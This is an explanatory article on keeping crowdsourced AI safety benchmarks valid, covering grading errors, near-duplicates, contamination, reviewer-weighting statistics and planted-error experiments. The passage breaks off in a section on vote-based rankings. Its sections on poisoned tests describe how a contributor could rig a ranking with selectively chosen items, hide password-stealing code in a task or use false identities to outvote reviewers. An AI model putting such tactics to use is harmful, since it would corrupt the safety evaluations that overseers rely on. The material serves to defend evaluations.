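# Keeping crowdsourced AI safety test collections valid as they grow

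## What shared safety test collections are and how they go wrong

An AI safety test collection is a set of questions and tasks that researchers give to an AI model to see whether it behaves acceptably, such as by refusing to help with a crime or leaving alone a file it has no permission to delete. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which take in and produce text. Companies run such collections before they release a model, and outside evaluators run them to check on the companies. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) notes that regulation, notably the European Union's AI Act, is making these collections a standard tool. Some collections come from a single team. Others take tests from volunteers, contest entrants and outside researchers, which widens what they cover but also lets in tests that are wrong, repeated or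 planted to mislead.

### From a test item to a claim about a model

A test item is one prompt or task together with the rule for judging the model's response. The grader decides whether a response passes, and it may be an answer key, a program, a person or another model. A suite is a maintained collection of test items whose results people report together. Researchers often call a published suite a benchmark. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "task" for a test with its success criteria, while *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "test item" for the question or problem alone. The wider meaning, which includes the judging rule, is more useful here because a sound prompt with a faulty grader still produces a wrong result.

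A small refusal test might ask how to get into a neighbour's locked letterbox unseen, where the safe response is to decline. The grader is a short program that searches the response for stock refusal phrases and records a pass if it finds one. One such list, in *Think Before Refusal* (2025), has about twenty entries, including "I cannot", "I am sorry" and "I don't". If the model answers only "I think it's illegal to do so", any person would read that as a refusal, but the program finds no listed phrase and records a failure. *REFLECTOR* (2026) cites this sentence as one that phrase matching counts as a successful attack. The grader can also pass an unsafe response, such as one that begins "I don't see why not" and then explains the method. *Think Before Refusal* therefore pairs its list with human review.

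If a suite has a hundred such items and a model declines all of them, but eight of its refusals use wording that isn't on the list, the pass rate (passes divided by items) is 92%. A reader will conclude that the model helped with 8% of harmful requests, when it helped with none.

Automatic graders can mislabel many responses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) compared its phrase-matching program with the majority label of three researchers on 200 responses and found 80% agreement. Graders that use a model also make mistakes. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), a small model helped decide which responses were refusals. A later screen, which the researchers checked against human annotators, marked 79,818 of 218,901 refusal verdicts (36.5%) as probably wrong, typically because the response had hedged at length and then answered. Grading errors can also obscure what a test is meant to measure. Anthropic's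 Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of capability rather than safety, where the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after researchers fixed the grading faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, though Anthropic does not separate the effects of the two changes.

Even with a perfect grader, a pass rate only describes how a model handled one list of items, and people usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it. Validity is the degree to which a suite's score supports the conclusion drawn from it, so the same suite can be valid for a modest claim but not for an ambitious one. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused about 81% of prompts for sexual content and about 85% of prompts on violence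 and extremism in a suite called AIR 2024. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of such requests in a large log of real chatbot conversations gave an estimated exposure to sexual content roughly ten times higher than to violence and extremism. The paper acknowledges that the log is not a representative sample of all users, but a gap that large would remain even with considerable sampling error.

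### Why maintainers open suites to outsiders

A small team writes tests about the harms it can imagine, in the languages it speaks. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) documented the result in a catalogue of 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models, published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 were only in English and ten were only in Chinese. One dataset covered 106 languages, but by machine translation from English; the other 143 together covered 31. About half of the datasets were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few of the 144 contained conversations like those ordinary users have with a chatbot.

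A newer catalogue, Solanke's *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), lists 195 safety benchmarks, of which 165 (85%) are English-only. The earlier review found 78%, but the two used different inclusion rules, so the difference does not necessarily mean that coverage of other languages has declined. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks for agents, meaning models that act through software tools, and finds their definitions of harm overwhelmingly Western and English-centred. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) attributes missed harms to the fact that teams in a few jurisdictions write the standard tests and build in local assumptions.

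Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. The *SafetyPrompts* catalogue began with 44 datasets, and researchers and practitioners who saw the website suggested another 51. The call for suggestions went out on Twitter and Reddit, so the catalogue may well undercount work that circulates elsewhere. Contests such as the African Trust and Safety challenge look for test writers in places that the usual teams do not reach.

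Translation is a poor substitute for such people. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 21 resources in Hausa, Swahili and French. In one, the Hausa portion fell below the translation-quality threshold set in the resource's own paper, while the Swahili portion, produced by the same process, was well above it. The claim of multilingual coverage hid this difference. The case also suggests that maintainers of open suites are least able to check the contributions that add most, which are those in languages and settings the maintainers do not know.

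### Four problems, and a fifth that resembles one of them

A test is invalid if, through an honest mistake, it is wrong, ambiguous or unsolvable, or does not measure what it is meant to measure. The letterbox item is one example. Anthropic describes another, which the evaluation group METR found in its own suite. The instructions told models to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it. As a result, models that followed the instructions failed and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

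Near-duplicates are tests that differ in wording but measure the same thing. Each may be sound, but counting them as separate evidence is a mistake. *FUSE* (2026) reports that in a set of 200 questions about hazardous knowledge, 38 overlapped so heavily with others that the set amounted to 162 distinct questions. All the overlap came from a single source. The usual margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so treating the 200 as independent made the stated margin too narrow by a factor of √(200/162), or 1.11. For a model that passes 90% of the items, the 95% margin is about 4.6 percentage points instead of 4.2. That correction is small, but the check compared only runs of characters, so it would miss a test that a contributor had rewritten in different words. Suites also borrow from each other. Röttger and colleagues found that 34 of the 59 datasets published in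 2024 took some or all of their content from older ones, so two suites may agree because they contain the same tests.

A poisoned test is one that someone submits to distort results or harm the people who use it. A developer might submit dozens of items that its own model passes and a rival's model fails. The code that comes with a task might steal passwords from the evaluator's machine. Someone might also reverse an answer key, which looks exactly like an honest mistake. Telling the two apart requires provenance, the record of who made a test, from what, when, and how it has changed. Provenance is itself vulnerable to the Sybil attack, in which one person uses many false identities to gain influence, for example by outvoting honest reviewers.

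The last of the four problems, lopsided coverage, comes from who chooses to contribute. Volunteers write about what they know or find interesting, and contest entrants write about what wins prizes. Benchmarks built by professional teams are uneven too. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues sorted the prompts of five open safety benchmarks by meaning and found one weighted towards privacy and another towards self-harm (*Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, 2025). Even if every item in such a collection is correct, the overall score can mislead, because an average over items gives the most weight to the topics with the most items.

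Contamination differs from poisoning. It occurs when test content reaches a model's training data, so that the score reflects memory. This can happen by accident when a developer's software collects a public suite from the web along with everything else. A reviewer who reads a contaminated item will find nothing wrong, because the item itself is still correct. The common defence is hidden tests, which maintainers keep from the public and from model developers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. An open suite can keep its tests hidden only partly, because the person who contributed a hidden test knows what is in it.

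### The life of a contribution

A contribution typically passes through six stages, and each can catch some problems and not others.

| Stage | What happens | What it can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | A contributor sends the item, its grader and a statement of origin | Missing provenance | False statements of origin |
| Triage | Maintainers, or a program, sort submissions into those worth full review and those not | Broken files, exact copies, floods from one account | Plausible items with wrong answers |
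| Admission review | Reviewers attempt the item, test the grader and compare the item with the existing suite | Invalid tests, near-duplicates, crude poisoning | Errors outside the reviewers' languages and fields |
| Release | Maintainers publish a numbered version and describe its contents | Lopsided coverage, which shows only in the whole | Faults in single items |
| Later review | Users and maintainers re-examine items in the light of model responses, then correct or remove them | Invalid and poisoned tests that odd results expose; some contamination | Faults in items that nobody reads again |
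| Retirement | Maintainers withdraw items or a whole suite and notify users | Outdated, contaminated or too-easy tests | Old scores that people go on quoting |

Anthropic suggests two rules for reviewing a test before it is admitted. Two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on a response, and the test's author should supply a reference solution, a known answer that passes the grader, to prove that the task can be done. It is less clear how much full human review adds to automatic filters. Before the release of *ATBench* (2026), a set of 1,000 recorded agent runs labeled safe or unsafe, five reviewers checked the whole set and changed five of these labels. The filters may have already caught most of the errors, but the reviewers belonged to the team that built the set, and outsiders might have disputed more labels.

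How a suite is released matters because its contents change as it grows. Evaluators need a pinned version, which is a reference to one exact, unchangeable copy of a test or its code. Otherwise, two laboratories can report scores on the "same" suite after running different items. Measures that share a name can cause similar confusion. Solanke found that "safety score" meant strict non-disclosure of forbidden information in one benchmark and a weighted judgement of medical safety in another.

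Later review catches faults that reading alone cannot, because some show only when models respond. In Anthropic's experience, a task that no capable model ever passes is more often broken than hard. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used a second model as a detector and examined cases where it confidently disagreed with the recorded verdict. The audit found defects in the scoring rule or model grader of four out of 44 alignment benchmarks. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which a label changed only if three human auditors all sided with the model. Both methods start from disagreement, so they miss errors that the detector shares. Many suites may get no such review, since Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale.

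San Joaquin and colleagues distinguish two ways to retire a test collection: partial withdrawal, for correctable labels or leaked items, and full withdrawal, for a task that is no longer meaningful. They want maintainers to publish the reasons, explain how to interpret past scores and allow appeals. They would let a government body or industry panel issue the withdrawal notice if the original developers can no longer be found.

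### What a review of 210 safety benchmarks found

To study how researchers build safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues coded 210 of them for the risks they cover, how they are scored and how the scores are linked to real harm. In 170 (81%), the tests target already documented risks, with triggers fixed in advance. Only two benchmarks were designed to find failures that nobody had foreseen. The main measure in 79% is a simple pass-or-fail proportion. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of harm, and 14 of those have a principled reason for the scale. About 89% use a fixed dataset. Only 34% specify which risks they leave out, so readers have to guess what a good score on the others does not cover. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and advises readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

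Two of its ten recommendations concern outside contributors. One is to set up portals where people who probe models for unsafe behaviour can submit what they find. The portals would validate submissions, credit contributors and number a new version for each change. The other is to keep revising a benchmark and to ask affected communities whether its scenarios match harms they actually experience, which the accompanying checklist rates as high effort. When the researchers applied that checklist to AIR 2024, the suite fully met 7 of 37 points and had no established infrastructure for community input.

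The case for opening up is persuasive on coverage but weaker on validity. Yu and colleagues want maintainers to validate submissions but set out no procedure, and they do not test whether a portal improves a suite or degrades it. They also regard systematic disagreement between demographic groups about what is harmful as information worth keeping. This is hard to reconcile with ordinary admission review, where a reviewer who follows Anthropic's two-expert rule would send such an item back as ambiguous. Maintainers who want to keep both the disagreement and the review need a way to record a contested verdict without treating it as an error.

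NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency, reports that consistent practices for valid AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge, so evidence on safeguards has to come from several kinds of source. Theory can show how few bad, repeated or hostile tests are enough to change a result, provided its assumptions hold. Experiments with planted errors can measure what share reviewers catch, because the experimenter knows the true number, though planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Audits of published test sets count real mistakes, but only those the auditors recognise, and they seldom reveal which earlier check failed. The operating records of Wikipedia, vulnerability databases, bug bounties, red-teaming events and open test repositories show how review copes with real workloads and real bad faith, but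 not how much went unnoticed. Technical records of origin can establish which key signed a file and whether the file has changed since, but not whether the test in it is correct.

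## Theory: how few bad, repeated or hostile tests change a result

A suite's score is an average, so we can calculate how many bad items it takes to change it. Honest mistakes in a few percent of the items usually shift every model's score by a similar amount. But someone who picks the same number of items to favour one model can make the wrong model rank first.

### Honest error

Suppose a fraction f of a suite's items is invalid. If a model passes a fraction s of the sound items and b of the invalid ones, its observed score is (1 − f)s + fb. The table applies this formula to a suite with 5% invalid items and two models, A and B, which pass 90% and 88% of the sound items.

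| Results on the invalid items | A's score | B's score | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models fail all of them | 85.5% | 83.6% | 1.9 points |
| Both models pass all of them | 90.5% | 88.6% | 1.9 points |
| A passes 30%, B passes 80% | 87.0% | 87.6% | −0.6 points |

When both models do equally well on the invalid items, A's lead is multiplied by 1 − f and the order stays the same. The order changes only if the faults favour B. The phrase-matching grader in the letterbox example can cause this, because it favours a model that always begins "I am sorry" over one that refuses in its own words. If A leads by g points on the sound items and B leads by d points on the invalid ones, B comes out ahead once f exceeds g/(g + d). In the last row of the table, that threshold is 2/52, or 3.8%. If A led by 10 points on the sound items, the threshold would be 10/60, or 16.7%.

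Invalid items distort claims about the level of risk more than rankings. Suppose model A gives harmful help on 1% of the sound items and model B on 2%, and both fail the 5% of items that are invalid. Their observed failure rates are 5.95% and 6.9%. B gives harmful help twice as often on sound items, but its observed failure rate is only 16% higher, and most of the recorded failures for both models come from invalid items. The distortion grows as models improve, because real failures become rarer while the share of invalid items stays the same. The scores alone do not show that share, f, so someone has to audit the items to find it.

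### Hostile selection

Suppose A passes 900 items in a suite of 1,000 and B passes 880. If a hostile contributor adds 21 items that only B passes, B leads by 901 to 900, and the added items make up 2.1% of the enlarged suite of 1,021. Someone who could alter existing answer keys would need to change only 11 items, because turning an item that only A passes into one that only B passes moves the gap by two.

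All 21 added items can be correct. The contributor can write ordinary tests, run both models on them and submit only those that B passes and A fails. If the two models failed independently, about 9% of new items would meet that condition, so the contributor would need about 240 drafts to get 21. Models tend to fail the same items, so more drafts would be needed, but a contributor can have an AI model write thousands. Every submitted item would pass an admission review that checks only for correctness, because the distortion comes from discarding the other drafts, which reviewers never see.

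The attack takes more items if the evaluator tests whether a lead is statistically significant. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models item by item instead of comparing their totals, since the difficulty of each item then largely cancels out. Suppose that only A passes 60 of the original items and only B passes 40. The standard error of the difference is about √(60 + 40), or 10 items, so A's lead of 20 is 2 standard errors, just above the usual threshold of 1.96. An evaluator who applied the same test to the enlarged suite would call 901 against 900 a tie. The contributor would need 44 items, or 4.2% of the enlarged suite, to give B a significant lead.

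That is about twice the work, which is still not much. The test has this limit because Miller treats the items in a suite as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of questions. A contributor who selects items by their results breaks that assumption, and no margin of error computed from the scores will reveal the problem.

Small leads are also hard to establish reliably. In an example with invented but plausible inputs, Miller finds that a suite needs about 969 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a two-point difference would take about 2,200.

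Rankings based on people's votes between pairs of responses can be even more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing as little as 0.003% of the votes could change the top-ranked model on a popular platform. This was the most fragile case, and votes are not test items, but the result shows that a narrow lead can depend on very few data points.

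### Near-duplicates

Near-duplicates make a suite's average result less precise. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance of an average. For groups of m items each, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r, where r, the intra-cluster correlation, describes how well the result on one item predicts the results on the others in its group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if all the items in a group always give the same result. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would produce an equally precise average.

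The next table shows what happens to 1,000 items in groups of 10 when a model passes half of them.

| r | Design effect | Equivalent independent items | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 526 | 2.2 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 | 3.7 points |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 110 | 4.8 points |

At r = 0.5, the 95% margin is about ±7.3 points, while an evaluator who ignored the grouping would report ±3.1.

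Real groups vary in size, and Miller gives a formula that allows for this. It starts from the ordinary variance and adds, for every pair of items in the same group, the product of their differences from the average score, divided by the square of the total number of items. If items in a group tend to score above or below average together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the formula to results from Anthropic models on three public capability tests. The corrected standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each passage. It was 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in ten languages.

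The MGSM figure implies an r of about 0.28. For anyone expanding a suite by translation, this means that ten language versions of one problem give less information about the overall score than three independent problems would, although they also give some information about each language.

The value of r differs so much between collections that evaluators can't assume one and should compute the correction each time. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance advice, generates its questions from written rules, about 45 to a rule. Across 30 models r averaged 0.896, so roughly 40 questions gave as much information as one independent question, and the top three models were statistically indistinguishable. By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for several votes on the same prompt left the margins of error in a large set of human comparisons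 practically unchanged. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for computing the correction, and says that the statistics have long existed but evaluators lacked a standard tool.

Using the formula requires knowing which items belong together, and in an open suite nobody may have recorded that. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used software to group prompts by similarity of meaning in four sets of attacks on language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Grouping also changed the scores. On one set, the plain average success rate was 31% against one small model and 21% against another. When people grouped the prompts by hand and each group counted equally, the rates were 20% and 23%, which reverses the order. The software's grouping gave 26% and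 24%, so the ranking of the two models depended on how the prompts were grouped.

Duplicates also weaken the evidence from a clean result, in which a model does nothing harmful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a result should move an evaluator's beliefs. If the model does harm on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts, seeing no harm on 520 independent prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. With a design effect of 5.5, the 520 prompts count as roughly 95 independent ones, and the same formula gives a factor of 1.6. An evaluator who started out undecided would be fairly confident in the lower rate in the first case, but only slightly more confident than before in the second.

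One remedy is to make similar tests share their weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) sets out conditions for weights that do this even if someone has arranged the items to manipulate the result. Such a scheme would weaken an attack that uses 21 rewordings of one question. It relies on a measure of distance between items, so it would not stop a contributor who picks 21 unrelated questions that favour B.

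### Adding whole tasks

Outsiders also contribute whole new tasks, and each can change how the models rank. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat the tasks as voters and the models as candidates. Some benchmarks average the task scores, while others use only each task's ranking of the models, typically by counting how often each model beats another.

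A well-known theorem limits benchmarks that use only each task's ordering of the models. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. For benchmarks, the conditions are that no single task always decides the outcome, that a model ranked above another on every task is also ranked above it overall, that the order of two models does not depend on a third, and that the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

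Ranking models by their number of wins violates the condition about third models. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks, in which the first two models tie with ten wins each. When a fourth model is added, the original three stay in the same order on every task, but the second model now leads the first by 19 wins to 16 because it beats the new model more often.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, but they have a related weakness. Suppose model A scores 90% on one task and 60% on another, while model B scores 70% and 76%. A leads on average, by 75% to 73%. Suppose some of the correct labels in the first task are then replaced with random ones, so that both models get half of those items right by luck. A still beats B on that task, but by less, and once more than a fifth of the labels are random, B leads overall. The noise affects both models in the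 same way, but it changes their order because the task A is better at has fewer sound items left, which gives the other task more influence on the average.

Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings. Diversity is how much a benchmark's tasks disagree about the order of the models. Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that irrelevant changes can produce. The irrelevant change was label noise for the averaging benchmarks and the addition of lower-ranked models for the others. More diverse benchmarks tended to be more sensitive. The correlation was 0.96 or 0.77 among the averaging benchmarks, depending on how one measures a change in ranking, and 0.61 or 0.50 among the others. OpenLLM, which mixes common-sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1,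 and noise could reverse the order of 54% of its pairs of models. SuperGLUE, whose tasks resemble one another, had a diversity of 0.13, and noise could reverse 12% of pairs.

These figures are worst cases because they come from a search for the most damaging noise. The search could randomise about 99% of the labels in a task, which almost removes the task from the benchmark. When at least half of the labels in every task are left intact, the figure for OpenLLM drops from 54% to 13%. The fitted trend also includes two artificial benchmarks designed to be extreme, one with random scores and one that repeats a single task 100 times.

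*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) rejects the condition that the rule must handle every combination of rankings, because real measurements have structure. It proves that simple majority comparisons give a consistent ranking if the measures are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be lined up so that scores on each measure peak at one model and fall with distance from it on either side. In a general-knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects, the measures were single-peaked for every subject in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%. The study combines rankings from measures such as accuracy and speed, so the figure doesn't transfer directly to a suite made of many tasks. But it suggests that maintainers can test whether a consistent ranking exists instead of assuming that one is impossible.

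Maintainers open a suite to outsiders largely to make it more diverse, so they should expect the overall ranking to become less stable as diversity grows. This instability doesn't necessarily mean the suite is flawed. If models rank differently on privacy tests than on self-harm tests, their overall ranking depends on how much weight each topic gets, and separate scores would be more informative. If a maintainer must publish a single number, fixing each topic's weight in advance at least prevents a large number of contributions on one topic from determining it.

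### Which reviewers to believe

If several people review each item, a majority vote gives a careless reviewer as much say as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the right answers. They applied this to medical records, where different observers note different things about the same patient. The method uses its current estimates of the error rates to calculate how likely each item is to be sound. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

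Suppose half of all submissions are sound, two reviewers are right 60% of the time, and a third is right 95% of the time. If the first two call an item sound and the third calls it unsound, the odds that it is sound are (0.6/0.4)² × (0.05/0.95), or about 0.12 to 1. That is a probability of 11%, so the more accurate reviewer outweighs the other two.

This works if the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Ten accounts that always agree because one person runs them will look like ten excellent reviewers, and honest people who disagree with them will look careless. Repeated verdicts from one AI model have a milder form of the same problem. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one test set, ten judgements by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements. The design effect formula limits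 the equivalent number of independent judgements to 1/r, so at r = 0.5 a thousand repeats carry no more information than two independent judgements.

#### False identities

Asking for more reviewers helps only if they are different people. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examines this problem in computer networks with no central authority, and its argument also applies to anonymous contributors. If a system requires newcomers to complete a resource-intensive task, such as solving a puzzle, someone with ten times the minimum resources can pass as ten participants. Unless everyone has to do the task at the same time, even that limit disappears, because one person can repeat it under different names. An open suite that admits reviewers through a qualifying test they can take whenever they choose has this weakness.

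Vouching works no better, because if the system accepts anyone whom q existing members recommend, q dishonest members can recommend as many invented people as they like. Douceur concludes that a system without a central authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all of them check all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest participants. None of these conditions is realistic for a large network.

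The maintainers of most test suites do act as a central authority, and they can require contributors to identify themselves. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely, but notes that someone has to make sure each person gets just one certificate. In practice that means manual or in-person checks, which are costly and slow, and could put off the volunteers whom maintainers of an open suite most want to reach.

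#### A few trusted ratings

Maintainers who cannot verify everyone may still be able to check a few items themselves. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a maintainer who does this can use raters' scores to pick out the best items with only a small loss of average quality, ε, even if most raters are hostile, collude and know how the honest ones behave. In their setting, a fraction α of the raters is reliable, and the system assigns items to raters at random.

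Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form a large block. There can be at most 1/α separate blocks of that size. The maintainer rates a small random set of items and checks which block matches those ratings. Two raters will seldom have rated the same items, so the method first fills in the missing ratings, assuming that a few patterns of opinion explain most of the ratings.

The maintainer's own trusted ratings are essential once honest raters are in the minority. Hostile raters could then copy the honest raters' behaviour exactly but with the items shuffled, so that they praise bad items as consistently as the honest raters praise good ones. The maintainer could not tell which group to believe without comparing both groups' ratings with the trusted ones. The number of trusted ratings required does not grow with the size of the suite.

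Under the theorem, the maintainer's workload is more manageable than the raters'. The number of ratings needed from each rater grows with 1/α³ and 1/ε⁴. Suppose half the raters are reliable, half the items are good and the tolerated loss is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem leaves out constant factors, but setting them to one gives about 740 ratings for the maintainer and 160,000 for each rater. Most suites have fewer than 160,000 items. Steinhardt and colleagues say their bound is probably not the best possible. They hope for a bound that would reduce the number for each rater to about 140, but they do not prove it.

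False identities can lower α, because α is a share of accounts, not people. If one person adds 900 accounts to 100 honest ones, α falls to 0.1, and each rater's burden under the theorem is 125 times what it would be if half the accounts were honest. A few trusted ratings therefore reduce the need for identity checks but don't eliminate it. The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, so it doesn't cover mistakes they all share.

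### Screening and sampling

Even a good filter can leave a mostly unsound pool when few submissions are sound. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submissions are sound. A filter that passes 90% of sound items and 10% of unsound ones lets through 45 of the 50 sound items and 95 of the 950 unsound ones, so only 32% of the resulting pool is sound.

A second filter with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted items that are sound to 81%, and a third would raise it to 97%, but the three filters together would reject 27% of the sound items. These figures hold only if the filters make their mistakes independently. If the second reviewer misses the same flaws as the first, nearly all of the 95 bad items may pass again. A single filter could reach 95% only if it let through no more than one in 400 unsound items.

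It may be easier to improve the submissions themselves. If half of them were sound, the original filter would produce a pool that is 90% sound. Anthropic's rule about reference solutions might improve submissions somewhat, though each such requirement also takes up honest contributors' time.

Maintainers can check the admitted pool by drawing items at random and reviewing them closely. If a share p of the pool is bad, the chance that n random items include no bad ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 150 items, that chance drops below 5% once p reaches about 2%. A maintainer who finds no bad items among 150 can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 2% of the pool is bad. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 items, a number that Kaur also gives for harmful responses, and lowering it to 0.5% takes about 600.

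The sample has to be random and the reviewers have to be able to recognise bad items. If they notice only half of the bad items, a clean sample of 150 limits the bad share to about 4%, and if they notice one in five, to 10%. A clean sample sets no limit on faults that reviewers cannot see. The 21 hostile items in the earlier example have this kind of fault, because each is correct by itself. They also make up 2.1% of their suite, so even if reviewers could recognise them, a standard of "about 2%" would allow nearly enough of them to reverse a close ranking.

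Cost often keeps samples small. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe a public repository of AI evaluations in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. Contributors often check that a new evaluation works by running it on a random subset, up to $100 or 10–20% of the data. The paper warns that this can miss rare but important cases. In a suite of 1,021 items with 21 bad ones, a 10% sample has about an 11% chance of missing all the bad ones.

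### What the calculations leave out

All of these models assume that people's behaviour doesn't change. A filter that passes 10% of unsound items today will pass more once contributors learn how it works, and someone who plans to mislead will study it before submitting anything. Payment also changes what people submit, which a separate body of theory on bug bounties covers.

Filters can also be unfair in ways that quality figures don't show. Suppose reviewers accept 90% of the sound items in English but only 60% of those in Hausa, because they mistake unfamiliar phrasing for error. The accepted items may look excellent, but the collection loses some of the coverage that outside contributors were supposed to add. A maintainer would notice this only by comparing acceptance rates between languages.

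Most of the calculations about reviewers assume that each item has one true status. Where groups disagree about what is harmful, the Dawid-Skene method would estimate a high error rate for reviewers who consistently see harm where the majority sees none, and their verdicts would then count for less in every later decision.

Finally, an average weights every item equally, which works for studying scores but not for studying every kind of harm. A single task in a thousand can contain code that steals an evaluator's passwords without changing the score.

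## Experiments that plant false entries and poisoned tests

The calculations above use an assumed rate at which reviewers catch bad entries. Only a few people have measured this rate by planting errors in a live project, mostly in Wikipedia. Newer studies attack laboratory copies of rankings and benchmarks, usually without reviewers, and measure how much damage a bad entry does once it has been added.

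### False claims in Wikipedia, flawed patches in Linux

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, a communications scholar, made 13 false changes to 13 Wikipedia pages, some obvious and some subtle. He planned to fix any that remained after a couple of weeks, but editors corrected them all within hours, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia proves its amazing self-healing powers* (2004). Read's *Can Wikipedia Ever Make the Grade?* puts the time at under three hours and credits editors who regularly check a list of recent changes.

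This perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Halavais worked under a pseudonym, and an editor who catches one false claim can look up that user's other changes. The 13 changes may therefore have amounted to little more than one test, like a group of near-duplicate items. Even if editors had found each one independently, 13 out of 13 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 21%.

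The philosopher P.D. Magnus tried to avoid this problem in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008) by adding small "fibs" to the biographies of famous and less famous philosophers in a way meant to stop editors from tracing one fib to the next. Editors corrected between a third and a half of the fibs within 48 hours and marked some others as needing a citation, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *48 hours on wikipedia* (2008). The median time to correction was 2 hours 15 minutes, though corrections took about twice as long on lower-profile articles. The uncorrected fibs listed in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia* include a volume of poetry that Bertrand Russell supposedly published under the name Christian Bellows. Magnus repeated the study in 2023 and reports "surprisingly similar results" in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*.

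These figures suggest that editors either catch a false claim almost at once or leave it for a long time. Magnus watched for only two days, but Gregory Kohs later ran a months-long test with false claims in 30 articles. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, relays that the claim lasted for weeks or months in 63% of cases, or about 19 articles. If test suites work the same way, a maintainer can't count on later readers to find what admission review missed.

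Researchers at the University of Minnesota tried a similar experiment on Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers. They used false names to send its maintainers a few small patches that looked like bug fixes but would have introduced security flaws. They presented the results as evidence that an attacker could get such patches accepted. The Linux developers investigated and concluded that reviewers had rejected or ignored every faulty patch. The experiment used too few patches to establish how often reviewers catch faulty ones.

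The researchers said they had made sure no flawed patch entered the code. The maintainers objected that nobody had asked for their consent and they had spent time reviewing work sent in bad faith. In April 2021 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, banned contributions from the whole university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

The maintainers of a test suite could avoid most of this by running the experiment themselves. They could tell reviewers that some submissions will be false, without saying which, and remove those submissions before release. Reviewers who know this may read more carefully than usual, so the measured catch rate would probably be somewhat too high.

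### Rigged votes

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which is meant to stop people from voting for a favourite. It gives each model a rating, Q, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s)), where s sets the scale. It chooses the ratings that best fit all the votes.

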